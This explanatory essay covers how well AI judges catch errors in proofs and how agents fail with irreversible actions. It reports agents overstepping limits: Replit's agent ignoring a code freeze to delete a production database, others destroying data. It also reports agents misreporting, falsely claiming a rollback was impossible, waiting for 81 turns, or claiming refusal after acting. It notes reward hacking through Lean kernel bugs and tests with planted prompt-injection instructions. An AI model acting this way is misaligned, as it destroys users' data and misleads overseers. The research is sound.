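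A Go opponent punishes a wrong move almost at once, but a false step in a proof can go unnoticed for years. The 2026 paper *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* points out that everything after the false step can be "locally valid but globally unsound", with no visible sign of the error.

### Training a step-scoring model

A step-scoring model learns from labelled steps, which developers can get in two ways. The first is to have people mark each step right or wrong, which is slow for advanced mathematics. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500 hours of expert work to label 1,860 steps for their test *Hard2Verify*, or about 16 minutes per step.

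The second way is automatic. A program takes a partial solution, has a language model finish it several times, and checks the final answers. If any is right, the program labels the partial solution good. An *outcome value model* takes even less work to train. It learns to predict from each partial solution whether the finished one will have the right answer, much as a Go value network predicts the winner.

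Both automatic methods need a known answer to compare against, which proof problems usually lack. Pandit and colleagues note that these methods also reward a step for potentially leading to the right answer, whether or not the step is correct.

The developer must then combine the step scores into one score for the proof. Suppose a ten-step proof has one fatal step, which scores 0.30, while the other nine score 0.98 each. The table compares it with two sound proofs whose steps generally score slightly lower.

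| Proof | Average | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, one of them fatal | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Ten sound steps at 0.90 each | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Thirty sound steps at 0.95 each | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.95 |

Averaging the step scores ranks the broken proof above the first sound one. Using only the last step's score does the same if the fatal step comes earlier and the model scores each step separately. Using the last score makes more sense with an outcome value model, whose final score covers the whole solution.

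The product reflects the fatal step but also shrinks with length, so the thirty-step proof scores below the broken one. The minimum ranks all three correctly. But a longer proof still gives the model more chances to score a sound step too low. If it wrongly fails 5% of sound steps, independently, only 21% of sound thirty-step proofs will pass.

None of these methods helps if the model gives the fatal step 0.98 as well.

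### How often judges accept a wrong proof

ProcessBench, a 2024 test, asked models to find the first wrong step in solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad level. Most of its problems had a short final answer. The best step-scoring model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 out of 100 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*.

*Hard2Verify* contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. A solution counts as correct only if every step is correct and sufficiently justified. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

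Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges. Their main score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on correct samples and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores zero. They also report the ordinary mean. The two accuracies can be calculated from these two means, but the calculation doesn't show which accuracy is for correct samples. The weaker judges accepted nearly everything, so their higher accuracy must be the one for correct samples. For GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it could be either.

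| Judge | Score for judging whole solutions | Wrong solutions accepted | Score for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 6% or 14% | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 9% or 19% | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 41% | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 80% | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 84% | 2.5 |

The last column is lower because a judge can correctly reject a solution but misidentify the step that contains the error. That may be enough for a pass-or-fail decision, but an author repairing the proof needs to know where it fails.

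*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on finer grades with *IMO-GradingBench*, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Judges had to label each solution correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect, and the four groups were roughly equal in size. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, got 54.0% right, compared with about 25% for guessing. Confusing "partial" with "incorrect" also counts as an error, so the 46% error rate is not the share of wrong proofs that o3 accepted.

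The same paper reports a much better result for an automatic grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose average grades for 14 models had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with those of human experts. But each average covered 30 problems, so many individual errors cancelled out, and the grader had a reference solution and marking guidelines. A grader can therefore rank models well and still be unreliable on individual proofs.

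A reference solution makes a proof easier to judge because the judge can compare the two. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that pass-or-fail grading with a reference doesn't require a strong model. Finer grading remains difficult. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, 2026) planted subtle errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad. They measured agreement with expert grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two experts reached 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 with a reference and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

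Several of these models were too generous even when given the reference solution. On a seven-point scale, Kimi-K2.5 graded about 2.2 points too high on average and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro about 1.4 points too high, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 0.7 points too low. Ospanov and colleagues improved the results by having a model argue for each possible grade and then judge those arguments. This raised Gemini's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63, but the method needs a reference solution, which doesn't exist for new research.

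Tests on research mathematics are smaller and less precise. In *LemmaBench* (2026), experts reviewed 44 research-level proofs that an AI judge had accepted and judged 17% to 33% of them wrong, depending on which model wrote them.

The share of accepted proofs that are wrong depends on how many wrong proofs the judge receives, as well as on how often it accepts them. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of sound proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If half the proofs it receives are wrong, 10% of those it accepts will be wrong. If 90% are wrong, as may happen with very hard problems, the figure rises to 50%, although the judge is just as accurate as before.

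A test can also avoid judging proofs. MathArena, an evaluation platform, asks models to prove false statements. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to recognise whether the model claims to have one. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the judge agreed with a human on 95 of 100 responses. The test measures whether a model will claim to prove a false statement, but not whether it can find the wrong step in someone else's proof.

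### Longer proofs and subtler errors

Judges find a smaller share of the errors in research papers than in competition solutions. Barkallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each text and counted an error as found if any run flagged it. The model found about 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*, but only about 60% of the 109 known errors in the 100 papers they tested. It also flagged several other passages in each paper, some of which may contain real errors that the authors never reported.

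Research papers are longer than competition solutions, but their mathematics is also harder, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more.

The best evidence for an effect of length comes from the method that Barkallah and colleagues propose. A language model first rewrites the proof as short blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each block separately, taking as given the results that the block depends on. Each check is therefore about the same length however long the proof is.

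They tested the method with GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written research proofs, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. A single run of it found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% when the model read the whole proof at once. With either method, about three-quarters of the objections were justified. Reading less at a time seems to help, but the rewriting also makes every assumption explicit, and this alone may expose some errors.

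One error that the method caught in a competition solution shows how the two explanations overlap. An early result is that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. This difference is easy to miss when the two statements are pages apart, though it would be obvious if they were side by side. A ladder can similarly depend on a stone across the board.

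Other evidence suggests that judges miss errors because the errors are subtle. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions with the most steps, yet judges caught its errors most easily. They had the most trouble catching errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. The errors that one open-weight judge missed were also quite local. In one solution, Gemini proved a claim for a single input and then used it for all inputs. In another, Claude split an argument into cases and omitted one of them.

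None of these tests puts the same error into both a short proof and a long one, which would isolate the effect of length more cleanly. On present evidence, subtle errors are hard to catch in proofs of any length, and harder in long ones because the facts a judge needs to compare are further apart.

More computation can help, depending on how it is used. Pandit and colleagues found that longer reasoning raised one open model's score from 61 to 75, while a majority vote among many short judgements by a smaller model brought almost no gain. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of detecting a particular error and the runs are independent. At least one of eight runs will detect it 94% of the time, but a majority will do so only 6% of the time. For this reason, Barkallah and colleagues accept a proof only if every run accepts it, although this produces more false alarms.

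Repeated runs can't catch errors that the judge misses every time. On the 16 research proofs, more runs raised the share of errors found from 66% to 71% with blocks, and barely raised it without them.

### When a step-scorer guides the search

Judging steps as a model writes them lets a program stop bad attempts early. In *beam search*, a language model generates several possible next steps, a step-scoring model scores the resulting partial solutions, and the program keeps only the few with the highest scores. It repeats this until the solutions are complete.

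In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with having a model write complete solutions independently. They tested two 7-billion-parameter language models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. A method counted as solving a problem if at least one of its finished solutions had the right answer.

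With one finished solution per problem, search guided by a step-scoring model solved over 20 percentage points more of GSM8K than plain sampling did. That lead disappeared by 16 solutions, and at 32 search was about 5 points behind. On MATH, it ended nearly 30 points behind. Search guided by an outcome value model fell behind on MATH with only four solutions.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues looked for *valid* partial solutions, meaning those from which the language model reached the right answer in at least one of several attempts. In 77% to 89% of the cases where search with an outcome value model failed, the language model had produced valid partial solutions, but the program had discarded them all at some step.

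A wrong rejection is therefore the fatal error here, whereas for a judge grading a finished proof it is a wrong acceptance. If each selection has a 95% chance of keeping at least one valid partial solution, about 60% of searches will still have one after ten selections. Tree search in Go can eventually return to a move with a low prior, but this kind of beam search never returns to what it has discarded. With plain sampling, the scorer cannot discard anything.

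The gap was wider on hard problems, where people most need search. With the outcome value model and 32 solutions, search was 3 points behind on the easiest MATH problems and 24 points behind on the hardest. When training had included only easier problems, the gap on the hardest was 33 points.

These results overstate how well plain sampling would work for proofs. The researchers count one right solution among 32 as a success because they already have the answer. A mathematician with 32 proofs would still need a judge to choose among them. Both language models are also small by current standards, and a search that can backtrack should lose fewer valid solutions. Still, the experiment shows that a scorer can improve a small search and yet limit a large one.

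### Rewarding a model for finding its own faults

A developer can also train a model to assess its own proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in 2025, writes a proof and then an assessment of it. Part of its reward depends on the grade a separate judge gives the proof, and part on how well the model's own assessment agrees with that grade. The model therefore receives more reward for a flawed proof if its assessment identifies the flaw than if the assessment describes the proof as complete.

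*Hard2Verify* gives some reason to expect this to work. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was usually higher than the share they had written correctly. But Gemini caught its own errors less often than those of the other two models, so a model may be least able to detect its own errors.

The separate judge also limits what the model can learn. If neither the judge nor the model detects a false step, the proof gets a high grade, the model's self-assessment matches that grade, and training reinforces both the proof and the self-assessment.

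A similar problem arises without training when one model keeps revising a proof until another accepts it. Barkallah and colleagues describe earlier work on this failure, called a *cognitive well*, in which the grader misses the same basic mistake in a family of proofs. The remedy is to extract doubtful lemmas from the proof and check them in a fresh context. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports that its pipeline more than doubled an earlier pipeline's score on 30 olympiad-level problems, using the same base model and about a tenth of the budget. Human experts did the final grading, so the gain can't come from fooling the automatic grader.

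Training on planted errors has had more limited success. Ospanov and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on solutions in which another model had planted errors. With a reference solution, the smaller model's agreement with the correct grades rose from 0.02 to 0.35 and the larger one's from 0.36 to 0.47. Without a reference, both stayed below 0.1. The models seem to have become better at comparing a proof with a correct one, but not at finding faults without a reference.

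### Long proofs that stand

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, although these judges miss errors so often that long AI-written proofs might be expected to fail regularly. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns the permanent, which resembles the determinant of a matrix but has no minus signs. It implies that no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the matrix's size. Both proofs have Lean versions, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

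This success is part of a wider trend. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, leading experts on formal proof, write that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". Formal proof is also becoming available to ordinary mathematicians. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers. Only six months earlier, Barkallah and colleagues had written that formalising research could take experts months or years.

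These results show that a model can make errors and still complete a long proof. They don't show that learned judges have become reliable, because Lean replaces the judge at the point where a missed error would be fatal. When Lean rejects a step, the model can try again, so the error doesn't ruin the proof.

Suppose a model gets each formal step right in half its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a checker rejects the wrong ones. The chance of 20 failures in a row is about one in a million, so even with 10,000 steps, the model has about a 99% chance of completing the proof with no more than 20 attempts per step. Without a checker, the model would almost certainly make an error within the first few steps and might not notice it. Real attempts aren't independent, and a wrong plan can make a step impossible, but the model can then try another route.

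None of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had Lean code. Lean rejects a sign error that invalidates an argument, provided the code covers that argument.

### What Lean leaves to the reader

A correct formal proof may prove something other than what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, reports that about 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with some Lean code. In about 38 of 290 cases, according to a finding from the post quoted by the commenter theHigherGeometer (2026), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

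One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. The corollary is impressive in itself, but a reader who saw that Lean had accepted the code might wrongly conclude that Lean had checked the whole conjecture.

Definitions can mislead in the same way. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven small files that all compile. Five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another classifies 1 as prime. Three of the tricks use misleading definitions or types, and every automated check accepts them because the proofs are valid for those definitions. Only someone who reads the definitions will notice. Two others rely on added assumptions or unfinished proofs, which a Lean command can list.

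The checker can also contain errors. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes work on the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, after two investigations in August into bugs that could let it accept a false proof. AI agents have been very effective at finding such weaknesses. If a developer rewards a model for getting proofs accepted, the model could earn the same reward by exploiting a bug as by proving the theorem.

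Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can have all of them recheck a proof. Claude wrote one of these kernels and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof. A false proof is much less likely to get past several separately written kernels than past one.

With those precautions, a reader can largely stop worrying about wrong steps and concentrate on the statement, its definitions and its assumptions. These are usually far shorter than the proof and don't have to get longer as it does. But judging whether they express the intended theorem still takes mathematical understanding, and if a language model does the judging, the whole result again depends on a learned evaluator's decision. Xena's post recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release.

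## Agents and actions that cannot be undone

When Lean rejects a proof step, nothing is lost and the model can try another. But an agent's command on a live system takes effect at once and may destroy something the agent can't restore.

### What the agent can restore

The same action can be irreversible for one actor and not for another. Deleting a file does little harm if the agent can restore it from a backup. If only an administrator can open the backup, the deletion is irreversible for the agent but not for the company. A payment is harder to classify because the recipient may have to agree to a refund and may already have acted on the payment.

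*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. Dropping a production database therefore counts as reversible only if the agent has an up-to-date backup, has the right to restore it, and does so before customers notice.

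Even simple restorations can go wrong. In tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased text that someone else had added since, and undoing a Git commit with the documented command didn't fully restore an unfinished merge.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes of increasing severity. They put 62% in the lowest class, which covers calls that only read data, and about a fifth in the highest, which includes anything that sends information to outsiders. One of them later reviewed 148 of these draft ratings with an AI model's help, keeping only 75 and making 67 more severe. If someone who helped write the classes changed almost half the ratings on review, an agent can't be expected to classify every action correctly.

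*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model can't make a mistaken action easier to undo, because that depends on the tools. This is true once the action has been taken, but a better model could avoid the action or delay it until the rest of the work has passed its checks.

### Dead ends

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, has a stricter concept called a *dead end*, a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever the agent does next. The bad outcome may come much later. For example, an agent can work for another hour after deleting a file it will need at the end.

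*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) looks for dead ends in the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. The reward is −1 for a bad outcome and 0 otherwise. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward after taking action *a* in state *s* and making the best choices from then on, so −*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome after that action. In a dead end, *Q* is −1 for every action.

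They then limit how often a policy may choose each action:

*π*(*s*, *a*) ≤ 1 + *Q*(*s*, *a*)

If an action leads to a bad outcome at least 80% of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. This rule forbids only actions certain to end badly, so it is too weak for long runs. Suppose that at each of 100 steps an agent has a safe option and a risky one that leads to a dead end 1% of the time. The rule lets the agent choose the risky option 99% of the time, and an agent that does so will reach a dead end in 63% of runs.

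Other methods estimate whether the actor can return to an earlier state. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses the fact that once a run enters an irreversible state, all its later states are irreversible too. Each run therefore has at most one boundary between reversible and irreversible states. If a developer can test individual states, binary search can find the boundary in a 1,000-step run with about ten tests.

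*Learning to Undo* (2025) describes an estimate that needs no such tests. It compares the order in which two states appear in recorded runs. For an action that leads from *s* to *s*′, the score is

*ψ* = (pairs in which *s*′ comes after *s*) / (all pairs of *s* and *s*′, in either order)

If a database goes from empty to full as often as from full to empty, the score is 0.5 and the change looks reversible. If no run goes from empty back to full, the score is 1. But the score reflects what the recorded agent did, so a deletion looks irreversible if the agent had a backup and never used it.

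*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) points out another weakness of the method. Once nothing is moving, the order of events doesn't distinguish an object that has fallen out of a robot's reach from one that rests safely on the table.

Shaik and Venkataraman's own benchmark tests robots that learn without anyone resetting the scene. In one task, a robot arm moves objects to targets on a table. As the targets moved closer to the edge across versions of the task, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. When the researchers added a shelf that caught falling objects within reach, objects left the table just as often, but none ended up out of reach. That zero is partly true by definition, because the robot can always reach the shelf. Still, the comparison shows that the same error rate can be harmless or ruinous, depending on whether the agent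 can recover.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. After a database query came back empty, the agent ran a command that erased the production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told Lemkin that it had panicked and that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

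The agent ignored an instruction, because the freeze applied regardless of what the query returned. It may also have misjudged the command, but its claim that it panicked is weak evidence of the cause. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the conversation, and may not be able to tell what produced its earlier output. The agent was also wrong that the data could not be recovered, and a less persistent user might have given up on it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones.

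Early in 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, described how he lost a production database while using Anthropic's Claude Code. He was moving another website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a tool that keeps a *state file* listing the infrastructure it manages:

1. Grigorev had changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore found no existing infrastructure on its list and began creating duplicates.
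2. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates.
3. He also copied over the old state file, which listed the live course platform, and the agent put it into use.
4. The agent ran Terraform's destroy command as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. The command deleted everything in the state file, including the course database and its automatic snapshots.

Here the agent lost track of the state. The command would have been reasonable if the file had listed only the duplicates. Grigorev acknowledged that he had relied too heavily on the agent and let the command run. Neither he nor the agent could undo the deletion, but Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see and restored the data about a day later.

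Such a loss can also go unnoticed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project then built correctly, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

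### Where long runs go wrong

Incidents show what can happen but not how often. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in stages, by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one, to find where agents break down. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by the smallest number of actions that could complete it, so an agent's wasted actions don't count. They ran variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4 more than 3,100 times on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

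As tasks got longer, success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came at shorter lengths in web and robot tasks than in operating-system and database tasks. The models tested date from 2025, so the exact lengths at which success dropped are weak evidence about current agents. The longer tasks also had more dependencies to track, so the effect of length can't be separated from that of difficulty.

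A language model sorted the failures by type. About 72.5% involved planning, misread instructions, trouble with the environment or earlier errors that carried forward. The rest involved limited memory, forgotten constraints or false assumptions. In one example, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before the transfer finished, so when the transfer failed, it had no backup to restore.

Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 agent runs on software, terminal and bioinformatics tasks and had human annotators mark the first mistake in each. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time. After a first mistake, 69.5% of runs failed, and in 38.5% the agent never acknowledged the error.

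Mistakes also came in clusters. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This clustering is much stronger than the self-conditioning effect alone would suggest, but an agent working from a wrong assumption naturally makes a series of wrong moves.

Feedback made a large difference. Agents on software tasks overlooked most of their mistakes but still solved 72% of them because failing tests exposed the errors. Agents on terminal tasks usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues treat this contrast as tentative because it comes from smaller samples.

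General language models were poor at finding the first mistake. The best of six judges identified it in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. Rahman and colleagues therefore trained Scout, a small 4-billion-parameter model, on the annotated runs. When Scout chose among several finished attempts at the same task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 75.6% to 78.0% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

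Choosing the best of several attempts is safe only if each runs in its own isolated copy of the system. Terminal-Bench had five attempts per task. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying something on a live system, the chance that at least one of five does so is 4.9%, and picking the best attempt afterwards doesn't undo the damage.

### One wrong step or slow drift

Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, where problems built up gradually. By that count, somewhat more than half of failures trace to a single mistake.

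Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, gives more weight to drift. The study uses runs of 22 models on 108 tasks, with three attempts at each task. In 515 of the 2,286 pairs of model and task, the same model both succeeded and failed, so neither its general ability nor the difficulty of the task can explain the difference. Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used for each task, then scored every run by its overlap with that list:

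overlap = (tools in both the run and the list) / (tools in either)

For example, a run that uses three tools from a list of four, plus two others, has an overlap of 3/6, or 0.5. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task, but there was no clear gap in the first half of the runs. Using a tool outside the list raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next call would also be outside it. Lee concludes that agents drift away from the usual solution and rules out a single early mistake as the typical cause of failure.

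The second conclusion is too strong, because the score records only tool names. Deleting the wrong file takes the same tool as deleting the right one, so the score does not reflect the mistake. Unusual tool calls later in the run could be attempts to repair the damage.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found mistakes made early in a run that caused failure later. They examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the larger of two collections, which had 88 of the runs, the fault that led to failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through. In 37 of those runs, it entered before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the error.

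In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. A language model annotated all these runs, and no human checked its annotations. Its instructions were to look for the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, which favours faults early in the run.

The studies suggest that most failures start with a single mistake, but that the mistake seldom makes failure inevitable right away. Irreversible actions are much rarer than failed runs. The safety audit by Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, of which 75% were irreversible, or about one for every 50 runs. The audit may have missed some, but most first mistakes still seem to be fatal because the agent doesn't correct them when it still could.

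### Going back to a checkpoint

If an agent can't repair its mistakes by continuing, it may do better to return to an earlier point. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves the agent's conversation and working files before each decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses a saved point and writes a note about what it has learned. The system then restores both the conversation and the files to that point and adds the note.

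They tested it on 82 long engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks without the system and 87.8% with it. Removing parts of the system shows what each contributes:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
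| Restores both but adds no note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the conversation was worse than not rewinding. The agent then continues from a conversation that no longer matches the files, much as Grigorev's agent worked from a state file that didn't match its task.

In one task, an agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files that it was supposed to preserve. Without rewinding, it created similar but not identical files. An agent that restarted got the originals back but lost its finished repairs. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before the program ran, kept the repairs and completed the task.

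The test conditions favoured the method. After each submission, the benchmark showed the agent which requirement it had failed first, and the agent had no limit on time or computing cost. Most real tasks provide neither this feedback nor unlimited resources. On all of Terminal-Bench 2.0 the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Restarting from the beginning with notes reached only 70.8%.

Rewinding also doesn't help when the agent repeats the same plan. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake. The low score in the table for runs without a note fits this explanation.

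AgentRewind restores only the files in its workspace. If an agent sends a payment and then returns to a point before it, the payment stands, and the agent may send it again on the next attempt.

### When a reply never arrives

Duplicate payments can happen without any rewinding. Suppose an agent asks a bank to transfer money and the connection fails before the bank's confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the transfer went through, so trying again might pay the bill twice and doing nothing might leave it unpaid.

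*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this fault in 12 business workflows. Each task was run with and without the fault, to distinguish agents that can't do the task from agents that can't recover. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the runs without the fault. When a fault-free run succeeded, the matching run with the fault succeeded only 46.7% of the time. When the system simply retried after every error, it produced duplicate effects in 53.3% of trials.

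The newer models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 did no better, recovering in about 21% of cases when the system simply retried. This is partly because the retry rule repeats a request whether or not the model has checked what happened.

An *idempotency key* solves this problem on the server. The agent attaches the same label to every attempt at a request, and the server ignores any request whose label it has already processed. Only three of the 12 workflows supported such keys, and recovery with them was just 33.2% for the two newer models. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12, recovery rose to 97.2% with no duplicates. The models hadn't changed, which supports the argument in *Revisable by Design* that the tools determine how serious an error is.

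The best remedy also depends on when the fault occurs. For four workflows, Sah and colleagues compared faults before, during and after the change on the server. The table gives the newer models' recovery rates.

| Method | Before the change | Partway through | After the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Try again with a key, where supported | 77% | 0% | 46% |
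| Check what happened, then try again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Retrying is safe before the change is made, because there is nothing to duplicate. A half-finished change is the hardest case. Checking helped in only one of the four workflows, because in the others the agent couldn't see the partial change or had no permitted way to repair it. With only four workflows, the exact rates could be quite different in other settings.

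### Asking before acting

When a system cannot roll back an action, any protection has to come before the action is taken. The system can ask a person to approve each risky action, but frequent requests take time, and people may stop reading them.

Waghmare and Sufi tested approval rules by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs, some of which contained planted instructions meant to mislead the agent. They could link 29 successful attacks to a specific action. For each rule, they counted how many of those actions it would have paused for approval, and how many approval requests it would have triggered in 1,209 harmless runs.

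| Rule | Attack actions caught | Questions in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask about anything that changes data | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Also ask when data the agent has read could leave the system | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The last rule caught 11 more attacks than the second, with only nine more questions. It caught those 11 only because it treated a website visit as a possible leak. It also produced roughly 1.6 questions per harmless run. A replay can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

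A second model can review actions instead of a person, but this has drawbacks too. When Zhuang and colleagues had a safety model reject actions it considered unsafe, GPT-5.4 completed markedly fewer tasks than it did without review.

The person approving an action also needs to know whether it can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out recovery steps and shows them to the reviewer before approval. The system doesn't simulate the full state after the action, so the recovery steps may fail.

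A control that reads only the agent's messages can come too late to prevent an irreversible action. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that some agents took such an action and then claimed to have refused the task.

Staged execution avoids many of these questions. The agent works on a copy, tests the result and shows a person the proposed changes before applying them to the live system. Replit's separation of databases follows this principle. If tests on the copy catch every error except those in the last two steps, an agent with a 1% error rate per step completes 98% of its 100-step tasks, instead of 37% when every error is final. In practice, tests miss some errors, and a trial run of an email or a payment can't have the same result as the real one.

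### Few critical steps

Staging works because most of an agent's steps aren't critical, unlike the moves of a ladder. An agent can usually reread a file, rerun a test or correct a line of code, but Black can't try E6, see how White answers and take the stone back. Of the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 30.5% succeeded after a first mistake.

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some software. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions but made only two changes outside its own records, the new account name and the message. It could have changed the name back, and it could have asked the right person at any time.

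Other tasks contain a short stretch that does resemble a ladder. In one task that Zhuang and colleagues built, an agent has to remove leaked passwords from a software project's history and recover coworkers' lost work. The lost work survives only in old commits that no branch points to, and removing the passwords requires discarding old commits. If the agent cleans the history first, it permanently destroys the work. It can repair mistakes in most of the other steps, but it has to recover the work before it removes the passwords.

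An agent therefore needs to recognise the critical step when it arrives, even though the step may look harmless. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with puzzles in which even reading can remove an option. The agent may travel back in time once to change a fact, but it can't change anything it has already read about. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the record they should have avoided in a quarter to three quarters of attempts, although they played perfectly when reading had no such effect. A one-sentence reminder in the rules removed a third to a half of these errors, and the same reminder on every record removed most of them.

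## Measuring reliability when one failure is too many

If an agent scores 90% on a leaderboard and completes each run with that probability, independently of the others, it completes eight in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). A company that gives it eight jobs a day will see at least one failure on most days. An average success rate also doesn't distinguish failures that only require a retry from failures that destroy something.

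### Succeeding every time

The benchmark paper *τ-bench* (2024) introduced a measure called *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") for agents that deal with customers. Pass^k is the chance that *k* independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of the *k* runs succeeds. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its pass^k is *pᵏ* and its pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

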